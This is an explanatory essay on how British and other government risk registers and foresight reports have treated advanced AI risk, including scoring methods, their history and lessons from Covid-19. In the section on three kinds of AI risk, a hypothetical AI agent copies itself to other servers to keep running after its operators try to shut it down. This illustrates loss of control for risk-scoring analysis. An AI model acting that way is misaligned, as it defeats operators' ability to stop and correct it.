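# How government risk registers and horizon scans have treated advanced AI risk

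## What risk registers and horizon scans are, and how they score a risk

A national risk register is a government's list of serious emergencies the country might face, such as pandemics, floods, power failures and terrorist attacks. Officials score each one for likelihood and impact, and usually make one department responsible for planning for it. Governments also run horizon scans, which are systematic searches for early signs of change that may matter later, usually with no scores or duties attached. Advanced AI has appeared in both kinds of document. The difference matters in practice because a risk on the register gets a responsible department and a plan, while a trend in a scan may not lead to any action.

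Britain has published a register since 2008, and it keeps two versions. Central government and local emergency planners work from the secret version, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The public version is the National Risk Register (NRR). The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It has 95 entries. The UK government counts 87 as standalone risks and eight as linked scenarios in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

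The UK government's *National Risk Register* (NRR, 2023) states that it now follows the structure and content of the secret National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), apart from a small number of sensitive items. A risk missing from the NRR may therefore still be in the NSRA, and most claims about the NSRA's AI content are inferences. The scoring method is less secret, since the government publishes a summary of it in the full NRR and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has released older internal guidance with much more detail.

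### What a register is for

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2010) explains that a register lets planners compare many possible emergencies on a broadly like-for-like basis and decide which to plan for. Officials pick scenarios that each represent a wider family of events, so the register was never meant to be complete. They then prepare for the consequences those events share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power, because a plan for coping with excess deaths, for example, is useful whatever caused them.

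Most readers are professionals. England's 38 local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies, use the national assessment to write registers for their own areas. Businesses, charities and academics use the public edition.

Horizon scanning starts earlier, before anyone can say what the emergency would be. The BCI, a professional body for people who plan for business disruption, describes it in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) as the systematic monitoring of political, economic, social, technological, environmental and security developments. Scenario exercises are a related method. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, the Government Office for Science, which brings scientific advice into British policymaking, built several possible futures for AI from six "critical uncertainties". The office marked the PDF version, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, as not a statement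 of government policy. Departments have no obligation to act on such a document.

An intelligence threat assessment is narrower than a risk register or a horizon scan. Analysts judge what particular people or states intend to do and what they can do, as when Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets the terrorism threat level. Those judgements feed into the register's scores for attacks, but they are of little use for scoring floods or power station failures.

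A company's risk list covers threats to that company. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the NSRA method, found that judging the risks to a plant or a global firm is "inherently different" from judging those to a country. Companies and the government also reach different results. In surveys by the BCI, only 3.4 per cent of respondents named a pandemic or similar disease as a top concern for the next five to ten years, although the government puts a pandemic among the worst risks on its list. Just over 40 per cent of organisations used national or industry registers in their own scanning.

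### From a proposal to a scenario

British officials first screen risks for the national list, which draws on departments' own risk registers. Guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry describes the entry tests for an earlier edition, when officials looked two years ahead. A risk had to meet the legal definition of a civil emergency or pose a serious threat to national security, and it had to be able to do considerable harm. It also had to be credible, which generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the coming year. (The guidance elsewhere gives this as 0.00001 per cent, but the correct figure is 0.001 per cent.) For an attack, officials could rely instead on credible evidence that someone had the intent and the capability, and that Britain was vulnerable.

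A cross-government steering group then considered whether the proposed scenario had consequences that no existing entry captured, or was much more likely than an entry with similar consequences. Proposals that did not qualify went onto a list of risks "under review". The guidance gives several reasons for putting a risk on that list, including that it is too unlikely, too similar to a more likely risk, or supported by too little evidence to assess. Officials now update the NSRA on a rolling basis, so they can add a new risk without waiting years for the next full edition.

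Every risk on the list has a lead department, the ministry responsible for it. The Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, describes this in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) as a clear line of accountability, in which the ministry with day-to-day responsibility for a subject identifies and assesses its serious risks and makes sure that plans exist. For pandemics this is the Department of Health and Social Care, as it confirmed in evidence to Parliament. According to the UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, if an emergency has no obvious lead department, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on which to choose and coordinates the response until one is chosen. That rule applies to emergencies already under way, so if a risk has no lead department beforehand, nobody is responsible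 for writing its scenario.

The owner's first main task is to set out a scenario. Officials call it the reasonable worst-case scenario and define it as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. It is meant to make scores comparable, not to forecast what will happen. Without a common rule, one department might submit its worst case and another its best. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's guidance, the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on suitable background material, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. Whoever decides which extremes to exclude also decides how bad the risk can appear in the assessment. Owners can add further scenarios where the impacts or the planning would differ substantially. The government is reviewing the NSRA method with multiple scenarios in mind and plans to introduce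 changes from 2027.

### Scoring likelihood and impact

The likelihood score reflects the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. The period is five years for non-malicious risks, such as accidents, disease and weather, and two years for malicious ones, because hostile threats can change much faster. Owners estimate a percentage and convert it to a score. In the UK government's 2026 guide, a chance under 0.2 per cent scores 1, 0.2 to 1 per cent scores 2, 1 to 5 per cent scores 3, 5 to 25 per cent scores 4, and anything over 25 per cent scores 5. Each threshold is five times the one below it. The top band starts at only 25 per cent because everything on the list is fairly unlikely.

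These chances cover the whole assessment period, not a single year. If the danger is the same every year, a score of 4 means a chance of roughly 1 to 6 per cent a year for a natural hazard and about 2.5 to 13 per cent a year for a terrorist attack, which is assessed over only two years.

Departments estimate the percentages differently depending on the type of risk. For a flood or an industrial accident, the risk's owner uses data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) describes how assessors weigh the attacker's intent against the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability. They express the result as one percentage, using British intelligence's standard probability scale, so that attacks and floods can appear on the same chart.

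Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Owners score each from 0 to 5, and officials turn the scores into a single overall level. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) printed example thresholds for three of the measures, the same as in 2023.

| Impact level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
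|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

At least the middle of the scale appears unchanged in the 2026 edition. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* that "moderate" still means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions. The top level has no upper limit, so an event that kills 2,000 people gets the same score as one that kills a million. Assessors mainly count harm done in Britain, even when the event happens abroad.

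Owners rate their confidence in their scores, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside factors that could change the result. The full register shows this rating as lines extending from the dot on each risk's chart. A long line means the true score could plausibly be some distance from the dot.

Panels of experts from industry, academia, charities and government then check the assessments for weak information, hidden uncertainty and inconsistent scores. Each panel now has an independent chair. Under older guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) also released, the Cabinet Office's emergency planners were to pass the panels' recommendations to the risk owners "for their consideration". In 2026 the lead department still owns both the risk and its assessment, so an expert can object to a score but cannot change it.

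### Reading the pandemic entry

Officials finally plot the risks on a grid, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. They group some of the most sensitive risks, such as attacks on infrastructure, and plot the average. On the 2026 grid the pandemic is number 56, at impact 5 and likelihood 4, which means the government puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic within five years at between 5 and 25 per cent. Only the failure of water infrastructure shares that square, and the BCI reads the two as the most severe risks on the register.

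The scenario behind the dot, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic* entry from the previous edition, is a respiratory disease that makes half the population ill over an emergency of at least nine months. Of those who fall ill, 4 per cent need hospital care and 2.5 per cent die. Half of Britain is about 33.5 million people, which gives the entry's 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths. The scenario leaves out any benefit from government measures or from people changing their behaviour. It describes what planners would have to prevent or cope with. The 2026 guide keeps the assumption that half the population falls ill.

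Under the older guidance, officials coloured the grid from green to red. A red risk was likely to need its own plan, while planners could cover lesser risks with generic arrangements for common consequences. A pandemic is clearly a red risk. Its entry lists the capabilities the country would need, including disease surveillance, testing and contact tracing that can expand quickly, stockpiles of protective equipment, and local and national plans for managing the dead. Officials also draw planning assumptions from the scenarios for all the listed risks. In 2026 they assessed 23 national response capabilities against these assumptions, and a dedicated team challenged the assessments.

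Policymakers also use the register's numbers. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026, uses its figures for illness, hospital admissions and deaths. Alongside the strategy, ministers announced about £1 billion for health protection, according to the UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, and promised to keep replenishing the stockpiles and to review each department's pandemic plan. The government has also run Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history. The grid can't be credited with all of this, since any government would have wanted a pandemic strategy after Covid-19, but the register entry gave planners a common set of numbers and made a department accountable for them.

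### Acute and chronic risks

The procedure works best on what British officials call acute risks, which are discrete, time-bound events that require an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a continuous, long-term problem that wears down security, the economy or ways of life. Climate change is a chronic risk that makes some acute risks, such as floods, more likely.

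Chronic risks can be scored, but the procedure doesn't suit them well. The older guidance told owners to write the scenario for a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a specified period. The UK government has since moved these risks into a separate publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* (CRA) of July 2025, which covers 26 of them. It said their "systemic and enduring nature" made assessments based on probability less effective. Instead of scoring the risks, analysts reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped which risks feed into which others. The CRA describes how each problem stands now and where it might lead, but doesn't give it a likelihood band or a place on the grid.

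Whenever officials update the NSRA or the NRR, risk owners must give evidence of how chronic risks show up in acute events or make them worse. AI is on the chronic list, and the 2026 guide gives its "evolving impact" as an example of a chronic risk. The chronic label fits some dangers of advanced AI much better than others.

### Three kinds of advanced AI risk

Advanced AI risk means severe harm from highly capable AI, which can come from misuse, loss of control or wide disruption of society. Each of these fits on a register better if an official can describe it as a single event with a date. The judgements that follow are inferences from the published method, because the government has not released any internal attempt to score these risks.

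AI misuse is easy to fit into a risk register. Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to write malware and shuts down a water company's control systems. The event has an attacker, a target, a date and a cost. The 2026 register already includes a cyber attack on water infrastructure, with a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and a moderate impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine. To account for AI, officials need only raise their estimate of what attackers can do. The UK government makes a similar link in the CRA, where AI contributes to cyber attacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. As a result, AI gets no entry of its own. The emergency is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the malware, so under the older tests a separate AI scenario would look like a duplicate.

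The chronic label seems right for wide disruption of society, which is hard to date. One example from the CRA is the automation of office work, which could leave fewer people in employment and so reduce the income tax that the state collects. An emergency committee could do little about a decade of lost jobs. An official could still use the older method and write a scenario in which unemployment rises by a set number of points within two years, but the threshold would be arbitrary, and the remedies would lie in tax, training and welfare policy, well outside emergency planning.

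Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human oversight in ways that people cannot readily stop or reverse. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's computers might copy itself to servers elsewhere and keep working after its operators try to shut it down. On paper this is an acute event, because it can be dated to the day the operators find they cannot shut the agent down, and somebody would need to respond within hours.

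The rest of the form is harder to fill in. Owners estimate how likely accidents are from data and models, but nobody has a dataset of such events on a national scale. They estimate how likely attacks are from a perpetrator's intent, but here there may be no human perpetrator. It is also unclear whether to use the five-year or the two-year period. The worst plausible version could be anything from a week of disruption at one firm to irreversible harm, and the instruction to leave out highly unlikely extremes doesn't help owners choose when people disagree about how unlikely those extremes are. The event might also disrupt power, payments and telephones at the same time, but under the older guidance the NSRA assessed single events and did not score several risks occurring together.

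Officials can still enter a risk when records are thin, because the method allows for expert judgement and the confidence rating is there to let them publish a score they are unsure of. But the same guidance let officials set a risk aside when there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". A risk owner with weak evidence about loss of control could therefore justify either choice under the rules: scoring it with a very long uncertainty line or leaving it under review.

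## 2004 to 2019: registers without AI, and foresight reports that mentioned it

Britain's register grew out of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which defined an emergency in law and required emergency services and councils to assess the risks in their own areas. From 2005 central government also made a secret assessment for the whole country, then called the National Risk Assessment, which looked five years ahead. The government first released a public version on 8 August 2008, which doesn't mention AI.

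The omission of AI in 2008 is understandable, because very few people would have argued then that it could cause a civil emergency by 2013. What officials meant by a technological risk matters more, because they kept roughly the same idea of it for the next decade.

### What the first registers counted as technology

The UK government's 2008 National Risk Register sorted risks into natural events, major accidents and malicious attacks. Technology came up in the last two. The accidents included fires, chemical leaks, dam failures, shipwrecks, plane crashes, and the loss of electricity, gas or water. One example was a fire at a telephone exchange in 1990 that cut off the whole Scarborough area, including the coastguard. The attacks included "electronic attack", a short entry mostly about people stealing information from government and company computers. In all these cases, the technology was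 a machine or network that could fail or be hacked.

Officials did include some events that had never happened. Britain's high-voltage grid had never shut down completely, but they described a nationwide blackout, called it one of the least likely scenarios in its group, and had a plan to restore power within three days. They also mentioned a terrorist nuclear bomb in the text and noted that it had no historical precedent, but left it out of the group of attacks they plotted on the chart.

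Two other choices kept long-term and unlikely risks out of the register. Officials left "longer term or broader global risks", such as climate change, to separate programmes, and they advised local planners that preparing for very unlikely events was probably a poor use of their time.

In an edition from the first half of the 2010s, the Cabinet Office explicitly applied the first of these exclusions to technology, leaving longer-term trends such as technological advances to the classified NSRA. The NSRA was separate from the assessment behind the public register until the government merged the two in 2019.

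The last edition of the decade, the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017), has no entry for AI either, though it treats technology more broadly. It has a full section on cyber attacks, which includes deaths among the possible consequences. It also covers "system failures", including the faulty software update that stopped 6.5 million customers of the Royal Bank of Scotland group from using some banking services in June 2012. This is about as close as the register came to an AI accident, since the software did something its owners didn't intend without anyone attacking it.

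For non-malicious risks, the 2017 edition used the same low probability threshold as the guidance that the Covid-19 inquiry released, but stated it as a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years. It also required evidence that the event could plausibly happen in that time, which was harder to meet. The Cabinet Office accepted that long-term trends could eventually produce "completely new risks", but it did not treat a trend in itself as an emergency.

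Other countries were building similar lists. The Netherlands adopted a national security strategy in 2007 and completed its first national risk assessment the following year. Dutch analysts wrote scenarios and scored them for likelihood and damage to five national interests, including physical safety and social and political stability, though the method has changed a good deal since. The early scenarios included floods, influenza and power failure. In 2008, British officials thought few countries, if any, had a system as established and broad as their own.

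The United States followed in 2011 with the Strategic National Risk Assessment, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The public summary lists 23 events, and AI isn't among them. It classes four as technological or accidental: food contamination, a chemical spill, a dam failure and a radiological release. The ten hostile acts include two kinds of cyber attack, one against data and one against physical infrastructure.

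The American assessors set unusually clear criteria. An event had to have a distinct beginning and end, and a direct link to homeland security. They excluded political, economic, environmental and social trends, even ones that might change the risks later. An official who wanted to raise AI in 2011 would have had to present it as a discrete event rather than a trend.

### Robots that vote

In December 2006 the Horizon Scanning Centre, a unit in the British government's Office of Science and Innovation, released 246 short papers known as the Sigma and Delta scans. The government had paid consultants for the work, which included the idea of robots having the vote. According to press coverage quoted in the Azara Blog's *More pointless "research" looking into the future* (2006), a partnership of the consultancy Outsights and the pollster Ipsos MORI compiled the scans with the Institute for the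 Future in the United States.

The paper that drew attention was "Robo-rights: Utopian Dream or Rise of the Machines?", which the roboticist Alan Winfield (2007), in *The Rights of Robot*, put at a little over 700 words. By his summary, it argued that if robots gain artificial intelligence, people may call for them to have human rights. In the paper's scenario, robots denied their rights could sue, and if they won, states would owe them income support, housing and possibly "robo-health care". They would also vote, pay tax and do military service, as The Register (2006) gleefully reported.

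The scans looked as far ahead as 2056. According to Slice of SciFi (2006), the paper gave no likelihood that anyone would build such a robot, and predicted that the issue would not come up for at least 20 years (until December 2026). The contractors had started with authoritative sources on existing trends, then added journals, blogs and interviews with "leading thinkers".

The press mostly reported the conditional statement as a forecast, as in Network Computing's headline *Robots Will Get Same Rights As Humans* (2006). Sir David King, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said the government was "not in the business of predicting the future" and wanted to explore the broadest range of possibilities. The blogger at Azara asked whether it was an April Fool's joke.

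This paper discussed what people might owe to robots, not what advanced AI might do to people, so it would be a stretch to call it an early warning. But it does show how freely a foresight unit could work. The unit could raise the subject without estimating a probability, finding a department to take responsibility, or saying how the emergency services should respond.

### Global Strategic Trends and Global Trends

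Two larger foresight series treated the subject more seriously. The Ministry of Defence's think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, published *Global Strategic Trends*, a long survey of the world for military planners. The 2010 edition looked to 2040, the 2014 edition to 2045, and the 2018 edition to 2050. The analysts used words such as "will", "likely" and "may" to show how sure they were of each statement.

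In 2014 they judged it likely that robots would be as common by 2045 as computers were then, and thought some countries might replace large numbers of soldiers with them. By 2018 AI and automation had become one of the main themes, including their effects on jobs and weapons and whether governments could keep up. Foresight reports therefore did sometimes state how likely a development was. But these judgements were about the spread of a technology over about 30 years, and a planner can't use them to work out how many hospital beds or engineers an emergency would require.

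The American series, *Global Trends*, came from the National Intelligence Council, which advises the head of US intelligence on long-range questions. (The US government closed the group that produced the series in 2025.) The 2008 report, which looked to 2025, included service robots among the technologies that might break through by then. The January 2017 report, *Paradox of Progress*, which looked as far as 20 years ahead, warned that automation and AI could change industries faster than economies could adjust, causing unemployment and closing off the usual route by which poor countries grow richer.

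*Global Trends 2030*, published in December 2012, separated trends it considered nearly certain from "game-changers" whose course was open. It then listed eight "black swans", events that would cause large-scale disruption, including a severe pandemic, a solar storm, nuclear war and the collapse of the European Union. AI wasn't on the list, even though the list had no five-year limit and events didn't need a responsible department. This omission is evidence against the view that foresight units were simply bolder. AI's absence from official documents in these years was partly due to what people believed about AI at the time, and a different method would not have fixed that.

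### The Blackett review

The British government did examine whether its method missed extreme risks. The Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence asked how government could minimise "strategic surprises from high impact low probability risks", and in autumn 2010 Sir John Beddington, King's successor as chief scientific adviser, convened a panel to answer them. Its 13 outside specialists included the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo. They met three times over nine months, and the Government Office for Science's page *High impact low probability risks* (2012) dates the published result to 13 January 2012.

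The Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2012) gives a good account of why experts miss risks. Some risks are well known to specialists but to hardly anyone else, such as a storm surge that overtops the Thames Barrier. Others have been identified but are poorly understood, and the panel gave severe space weather as an example. Almost no expert would think of a third kind, sometimes because these risks fall between two fields. The panel thought that wide and structured consultation could deal with most low-probability risks, since someone usually knows about them.

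Experts are reluctant to consider scenarios outside their "comfort zones", and they dismiss some ideas partly because their colleagues would find them improbable. Organisations may ignore a problem that looks too complex. An annex also discusses epistemic risk, the risk of being wrong. Scientists learn to treat a false alarm as a worse mistake than a missed danger, a habit that makes sense in a laboratory but serves them poorly when they advise on whether to evacuate a city. The annex suggests asking experts who aren't too afraid of raising a false alarm, but says nobody has settled how to identify them.

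The review made 11 recommendations. Seven were for all departments:

- make more use of outside experts;
- balance spending between these risks and others;
- improve warning systems, so as to catch early signs of unlikely but severe events;
- check whether measures against risks actually work;
- use probabilistic analysis where it is available;
- learn from near misses;
- work with behavioural scientists and specialists in communication.

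The other four recommendations concerned the National Risk Assessment itself. Under them, the Cabinet Office would bring in more scientific and technical experts to scrutinise the assessment, get departments to keep lists of suitable experts, encourage departments to try additional methods of estimating likelihood and impact, and consider risks that are linked or make each other worse.

One of the additional methods would have suited AI rather well. The risk researcher Ortwin Renn described risks by nine indicators, including whether the damage can be reversed and how long it lasts, and sorted them into classes named after Greek myths. In his "Pandora" class, people can only make assumptions about both the probability and the damage. Loss of control over an AI system would probably belong there, though this is an inference because the review uses other examples. An official in 2012 therefore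 had a published way to describe such a risk without claiming to know its probability.

None of the 11 recommendations addressed the entry rules. Another annex confirms that the assessment excluded scenarios "deemed to be extremely unlikely" and set aside proposals with too little evidence. That is hard to reconcile with the annex on epistemic risk, which says decision-makers should think through every possibility, "including the inconceivable". The panel offered better ways to judge submitted scenarios, but said much less about how a strange one would come to be submitted.

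### What became of the recommendations

The Cabinet Office's *Summary of Changes to the National Risk Register January 2011 Edition* (2012) reports no major changes to the style, format or scope of the 2012 register. This is weak evidence that the review had no effect, because officials had little time to act on the review and based the new edition on the 2011 assessment.

The 2017 edition is a fairer test. By then the Cabinet Office was consulting universities, industry and the network of departmental chief scientific advisers to identify risks, a step toward what the panel wanted. The edition still scored every risk on two axes, leaving out Renn's criteria of reversibility and persistence. Progress on linked risks was slower, since the later NSRA still scored events one at a time.

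The same complaints continued. In 2021 a House of Lords committee on extreme risks asked the government to take expert advice from a wider variety of sources, much as the panel's first recommendation had nearly ten years earlier. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to that inquiry, Sam Hilton argued that the NSRA still did a poor job of capturing low-probability, high-impact risks and risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate, though he credited officials with flagging emerging and linked risks. The UK Government accepted many of the committee's recommendations and said that a review of the NSRA method was already under way. The Blackett review seems to have improved the consultation but left the structure mostly as it was.

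### Why AI stayed in the foresight reports

By 2019, AI appeared regularly in foresight reports but had no entry in the public registers. The simplest explanation is that foresight teams looked 20 to 50 years ahead, while register officials looked only five. By that five-year standard, the 2017 register was right to omit advanced AI, which caused no national emergency in Britain between 2017 and 2022.

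The register's time horizon doesn't explain why so little happened in between. Climate change was also too slow for the register, but it got its own law, an independent committee, whose work the 2017 register cites, and a regular national risk assessment. AI had nothing comparable. A foresight team could describe it without giving it a score, a responsible department or a budget, and a reader alarmed by the description had nowhere obvious to send it. Because AI had no entry on the register, it had no lead department, so nobody had the job of writing the scenario that an entry required.

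That last step is partly an inference. Any department could propose a new risk, and the government has not published the rejected proposals or the list of risks under review, so someone may have submitted an AI scenario and had it turned down. The classified NSRA of the 2010s is a bigger gap, because the Cabinet Office said technological trends belonged there, and it could have covered AI. The public documents support only the narrower claim that AI was missing from what the government published and gave to ordinary planners.

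Some cases seem to go against this reading, because they show that the method could include risks that were poorly understood or had no precedent. Severe space weather, which the Blackett panel used as an example of a danger that people had identified but barely understood, was not in the 2008 register but had its own entry by 2017. The 2017 edition also charts large chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, including an improvised nuclear device, although terrorists had never carried out an attack on that scale.

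However, officials had more to work with for both of these risks than for AI. Solar storms had already damaged power grids, so officials could measure past damage and consult the electricity industry. For a nuclear attack, they could judge the intentions and capability of known groups, and the emergency services already had equipment and training for contamination. An official proposing to add an AI accident to the register in 2017 would have had no past event to measure, no attacker to assess and no existing team to respond.

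The government did publish a warning about extreme technological risk, in the chief scientific adviser's annual report for 2014. In a chapter titled *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, the Oxford researchers Beckstead and Ord (2014) argued that policymakers must take account of unlikely events that could cause human extinction, and they included AI among the technologies they discussed. This warning is much stronger than anything in the robot scan, and it was published under the name of the most senior scientist in government. But a notice in the report says that its views do not represent the policy of any government, and ministers had no duty to act on the chapter even if they agreed with all of it.

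Experts were also able to rate the subject. For its 2017 report on global risks, the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, surveyed experts on 12 emerging technologies. AI and robotics stood out, according to the Forum's *Under-Employed, Under-Inclusive and Under Threat* (2017). Scientific American's *The Future of Global Risk* reports that the experts rated them highest for potential benefits, potential harms and need for better governance. British officials knew the Forum's work well, and in 2008 had proudly quoted its praise for their system.

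The survey is a useful counterexample, but its experts only compared technologies with one another. Unlike a register, it didn't describe an emergency, estimate its chance within five years or say who would respond. Someone in government would still have had to turn "greatest potential harms" into a scenario, and nothing in the 2017 public register suggests that anyone had.

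## 2020 to 2024: what the pandemic revealed about the method

From 2005 until Covid-19, British officials ranked a flu pandemic as the most serious emergency the country faced. Covid-19 therefore tested the method on a type of danger that already had an entry, a score, a lead department and a national strategy, none of which AI had. The results were poor. A House of Lords committee, the Royal Academy of Engineering and a public inquiry later examined the method separately and largely agreed on its flaws.

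### Two disease scenarios

Before 2020 officials planned around two scenarios for human disease: a flu pandemic and an "emerging infectious disease", meaning a new illness other than flu, such as a novel coronavirus. In the 2017 public register they gave both a likelihood of 4 out of 5 over five years. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, recounts that they assumed flu could make up to half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, while an emerging disease could make several thousand ill and kill up to 100.

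The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since made the classified figures public. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) gives the assumptions from three successive assessments.

| Assessment | Flu pandemic: deaths | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

By 18 November 2021, Britain had recorded 166,730 deaths caused by Covid-19. That is more than 1,600 times the figure in the public register and more than 800 times the one in the 2019 assessment. When the Lords debated their committee's report in January 2023, the opening speaker put the toll at about 211,000, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes debates.

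The flu scenario was much closer. The toll by November 2021 was about a fifth of the 820,000 deaths that officials had assumed for flu in 2019, and well inside the range they had published in 2017. The comparison is rough because the flu scenario left out any government response, whereas the real deaths happened despite lockdowns and vaccines. The likelihood estimate also looks reasonable. Health officials put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3 per cent a year, or about 14 per cent over five years, because there had been three pandemics in the twentieth century. Officials had a fair idea of how bad a pandemic could be and how often one might come, but they wrongly assumed that only flu could cause one.

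### Where the figure of 200 deaths came from

The Department of Health took its numbers for an emerging disease from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, caused by a coronavirus that never spread widely in Britain. In February 2013 the department's expert committee on dangerous pathogens called an outbreak of an emerging disease "likely" and "probable", but said that "no estimate of likelihood or impact" could be suggested beyond that. The department still entered a number in the assessment, where it looked much like the numbers for risks with far better evidence. Hallett calls the reliance on SARS a significant error.

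Officials also assumed different responses to the two diseases. For flu, they assumed no countermeasures, reasoning that nobody could predict how well these would work against a particular virus. For an emerging disease, the 2019 assessment assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Hallett infers from the similar death figures that the 2014 and 2016 assessments did the same. The low death figure therefore depended on a successful response, and officials wrote no scenario in which contact tracing failed to contain a new virus.

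Each scenario had to represent a wider group of emergencies, and officials assumed that flu could stand for every pandemic. A coronavirus scenario would therefore have looked like a duplicate, even though such a pandemic would surely have met the likelihood threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year. But the two diseases needed different preparations. Britain had stocks of antiviral drugs for flu, which were of little use against a coronavirus, and it had no system for testing and tracing people on a large scale.

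Even for the smaller scenario, less planning had been done than readers of the assessments would have thought. Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote that the Department of Health had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan but never received one, and she was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. The closest documents were an interim plan from 2003 and another from 2014 for MERS, a related coronavirus, and both belonged to individual health agencies.

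The flu plans were also weak. In 2016, officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient" for a severe one. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning found that the government had not put the exercise's central lessons into practice by the time Covid-19 arrived.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

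Several departments told the inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. They were right about the virus itself, because no register could have specified in 2019 how SARS-CoV-2 would spread, whom it would kill or how often infected people would have no symptoms.

Katharine Hammond, who from 2016 to 2020 ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that compiled the assessments, gave a more practical defence. She told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably expect officials to plan for everything. They used the assessment to work out which capabilities the country needed, and relied on adapting those capabilities quickly when something unexpected happened. Writing several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff time than her unit had. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister,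 made a similar point about the limits of any such system: "Fore-knowledge is never complete: surprises occur."

Hallett agreed that no government can foresee everything, and that it was rational to have one scenario for a flu pandemic and another for a smaller outbreak like SARS. But she held that SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and that leaving it out was "a fundamental error" by the health department and Hammond's unit.

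Hallett has the stronger argument, because planners needed one more scenario, for a new respiratory disease that spreads as easily as flu and has no vaccine or drug, and they could have written it without identifying the virus. Hindsight does make that scenario look more obvious than it was. Experts across the West had advised that flu was the greatest threat of this kind, and Hallett says it still is.

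In February 2016, British officials held Exercise Alice, which rehearsed a large outbreak in Britain of MERS, a disease caused, like Covid-19, by a coronavirus. The exercise raised questions about quarantine and self-isolation, protective equipment, and testing in the community. But the following year, the public risk register put deaths from an emerging disease at up to 100.

### Prevention, side effects and groupthink

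Besides the missing scenario, the inquiry criticised officials for planning how to cope with a pandemic while giving little thought to stopping one. Matt Hancock, health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, called this a failure of "doctrine". Sir Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He thought officials had not considered enough how to stop a pandemic, but said it was also sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails. Officials can use a scenario without countermeasures for that plan, but not to work out how to reduce deaths.

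Senior scientists had complained about this for years. Sir Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the Prime Minister in October 2013 that officials used the assessment fairly well to handle emergencies and recover from them, but only "variably" to make decisions about prevention. He raised the problem twice more in 2014. In March 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment called the aim of supporting prevention "admirable", but did not want pursuing it to make the document less agile.

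Officials also assessed emergencies one at a time. In July 2019 Walport's successor, Sir Patrick Vallance, wrote to Hammond that the method didn't adequately capture how risks set off or worsen one another. She agreed to explore the problem. Eight months later the country went into lockdown, and nobody had assessed the risks of doing so. An official board later said the lockdown partly accounted for a 25 per cent fall in GDP between February and April 2020. The assessments also paid too little attention to long-term weaknesses, such as poor health and poverty, that make an emergency deadlier for some people than for others.

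Hallett blamed groupthink for some of this. She found that advisers had too little freedom to dissent, outsiders rarely challenged them, and ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and didn't question it enough. Witnesses to the Lords committee had described the same problem. Roger Hargreaves, Hammond's successor, said there had been "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would be flu. Piers Millett, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, said senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still kill millions of people.

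The experts were right that flu was the largest single threat, so their agreement was not necessarily groupthink. But "flu is the most likely pandemic" slowly became "prepare for flu", and nobody was responsible for questioning that step.

### The Lords committee on time, secrecy and AI

The Lords committee began work in October 2020 and heard from 85 witnesses. Its members also read one of the two classified versions of the NSRA. They concluded that the assessment was not rigorous enough to justify the confidence officials placed in it.

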